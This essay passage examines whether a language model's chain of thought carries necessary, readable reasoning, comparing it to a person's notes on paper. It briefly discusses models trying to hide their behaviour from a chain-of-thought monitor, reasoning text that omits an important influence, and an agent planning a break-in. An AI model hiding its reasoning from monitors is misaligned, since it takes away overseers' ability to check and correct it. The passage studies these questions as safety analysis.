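The maze results don't settle what happens on harder problems. A model that finds the path after writing nonsense evidently didn't need a valid record. It can also build up the path one move at a time as it writes its answer. For tasks that need more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform, *Ceiling of a Task* proves that the content of the chain is necessary and that no shallow calculation could have written it. The chain then has to contain results that the model worked out for that particular problem.

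Those results could still be written in a code that people can't read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models that needed a chain of thought to do well had difficulty hiding their behaviour from a monitor that read the chain of thought. This suggests people can follow at least some necessary reasoning. But the medical models that left out the patient's sex show that necessary text can still omit an important influence.

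Kambhampati and colleagues leave open whether the tokens can be meaningful, but they say that any meaning a person finds may be a by-product of imitating human text, and that further reinforcement learning could remove it. Korbak and colleagues also worry about reinforcement learning, but they want developers to preserve readable reasoning while they can. Kambhampati and colleagues would rather check the solution itself, which works well for a maze or a formal proof. It works less well for an agent planning to break into a computer system, because checking the result may mean waiting until the break-in has happened.

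### Paper and pencil

A person working through a long multiplication on paper may be thinking in words, in pictures or in neither. In any case, she needs the paper because she can't keep every intermediate result in her head. Without it she may fail at multiplications she otherwise does reliably, even though she follows the same rules. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) directly compares a model's text to this written work, noting that people have paper, Turing machines (simple theoretical computers) have tape, and language models have their context windows.

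This comparison explains the need for text better than the inner speech analogy does. It also fits the people who seemed to think without words, such as the men with aphasia and Einstein, since all of them could still write things down.

Writing on paper also changes the task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) applies an idea from the psychologist Donald Norman, who pointed out that a shopping list replaces recalling what to buy with the easier task of reading the list. A chain of thought can similarly let a model working out 27 × 14 look up the 270 it got from 27 × 10 instead of calculating it again.

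Some philosophers would count written notes as part of the thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that an external aid can be part of a mental process if it plays the right role in it. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) turns this into a test for AI agents, under which a memory can count as working memory if the agent consults it as it works and each use takes little time compared with a step of reasoning. A store inside the agent's own program, which takes about 100 microseconds to consult, could qualify, while one across a network, which takes about 110 milliseconds, is more like an external tool. A chain of thought is a good candidate, since the model can draw on it at every pass. Even if it is part of the model's thinking, other people may be unable to understand it, just as they may be unable to understand someone's private notes.

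Rough notes also leave a lot out. Someone who writes "carry 3" records what she needs next, but not how she got it or why she chose that method. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes chains of thought similarly, treating the text as a state, meaning the information a calculation needs to continue. Many different calculations could have led to the same state, so reading it doesn't reveal which one took place. This view is a sensible middle position between treating the tokens as a model's thoughts and treating them as meaningless. It also fits the tests that alter the text and measure the effect, which *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) recommends because a model's later output may not depend on what it has written.

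The comparison has limits. A person can think for a minute between two notes, while a standard transformer has to produce a token after every pass. Each token also carries little information. One model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe chooses each token from a vocabulary of 151,936, so a token can carry at most about 17 bits. The model's internal vector contains 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold almost two thousand times as much. This is one reason to pass the vector on directly, as Coconut does.

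People can make notes on paper in sketches, symbols or a private code, so comparing a model's written reasoning to such notes doesn't explain why it should be in English. Models write mostly in ordinary language because they learned from it, but they could move away from it even if they still needed notes. The need for notes can also shrink. People write down fewer steps as they get better at arithmetic, and models can do increasingly long tasks without any written reasoning.
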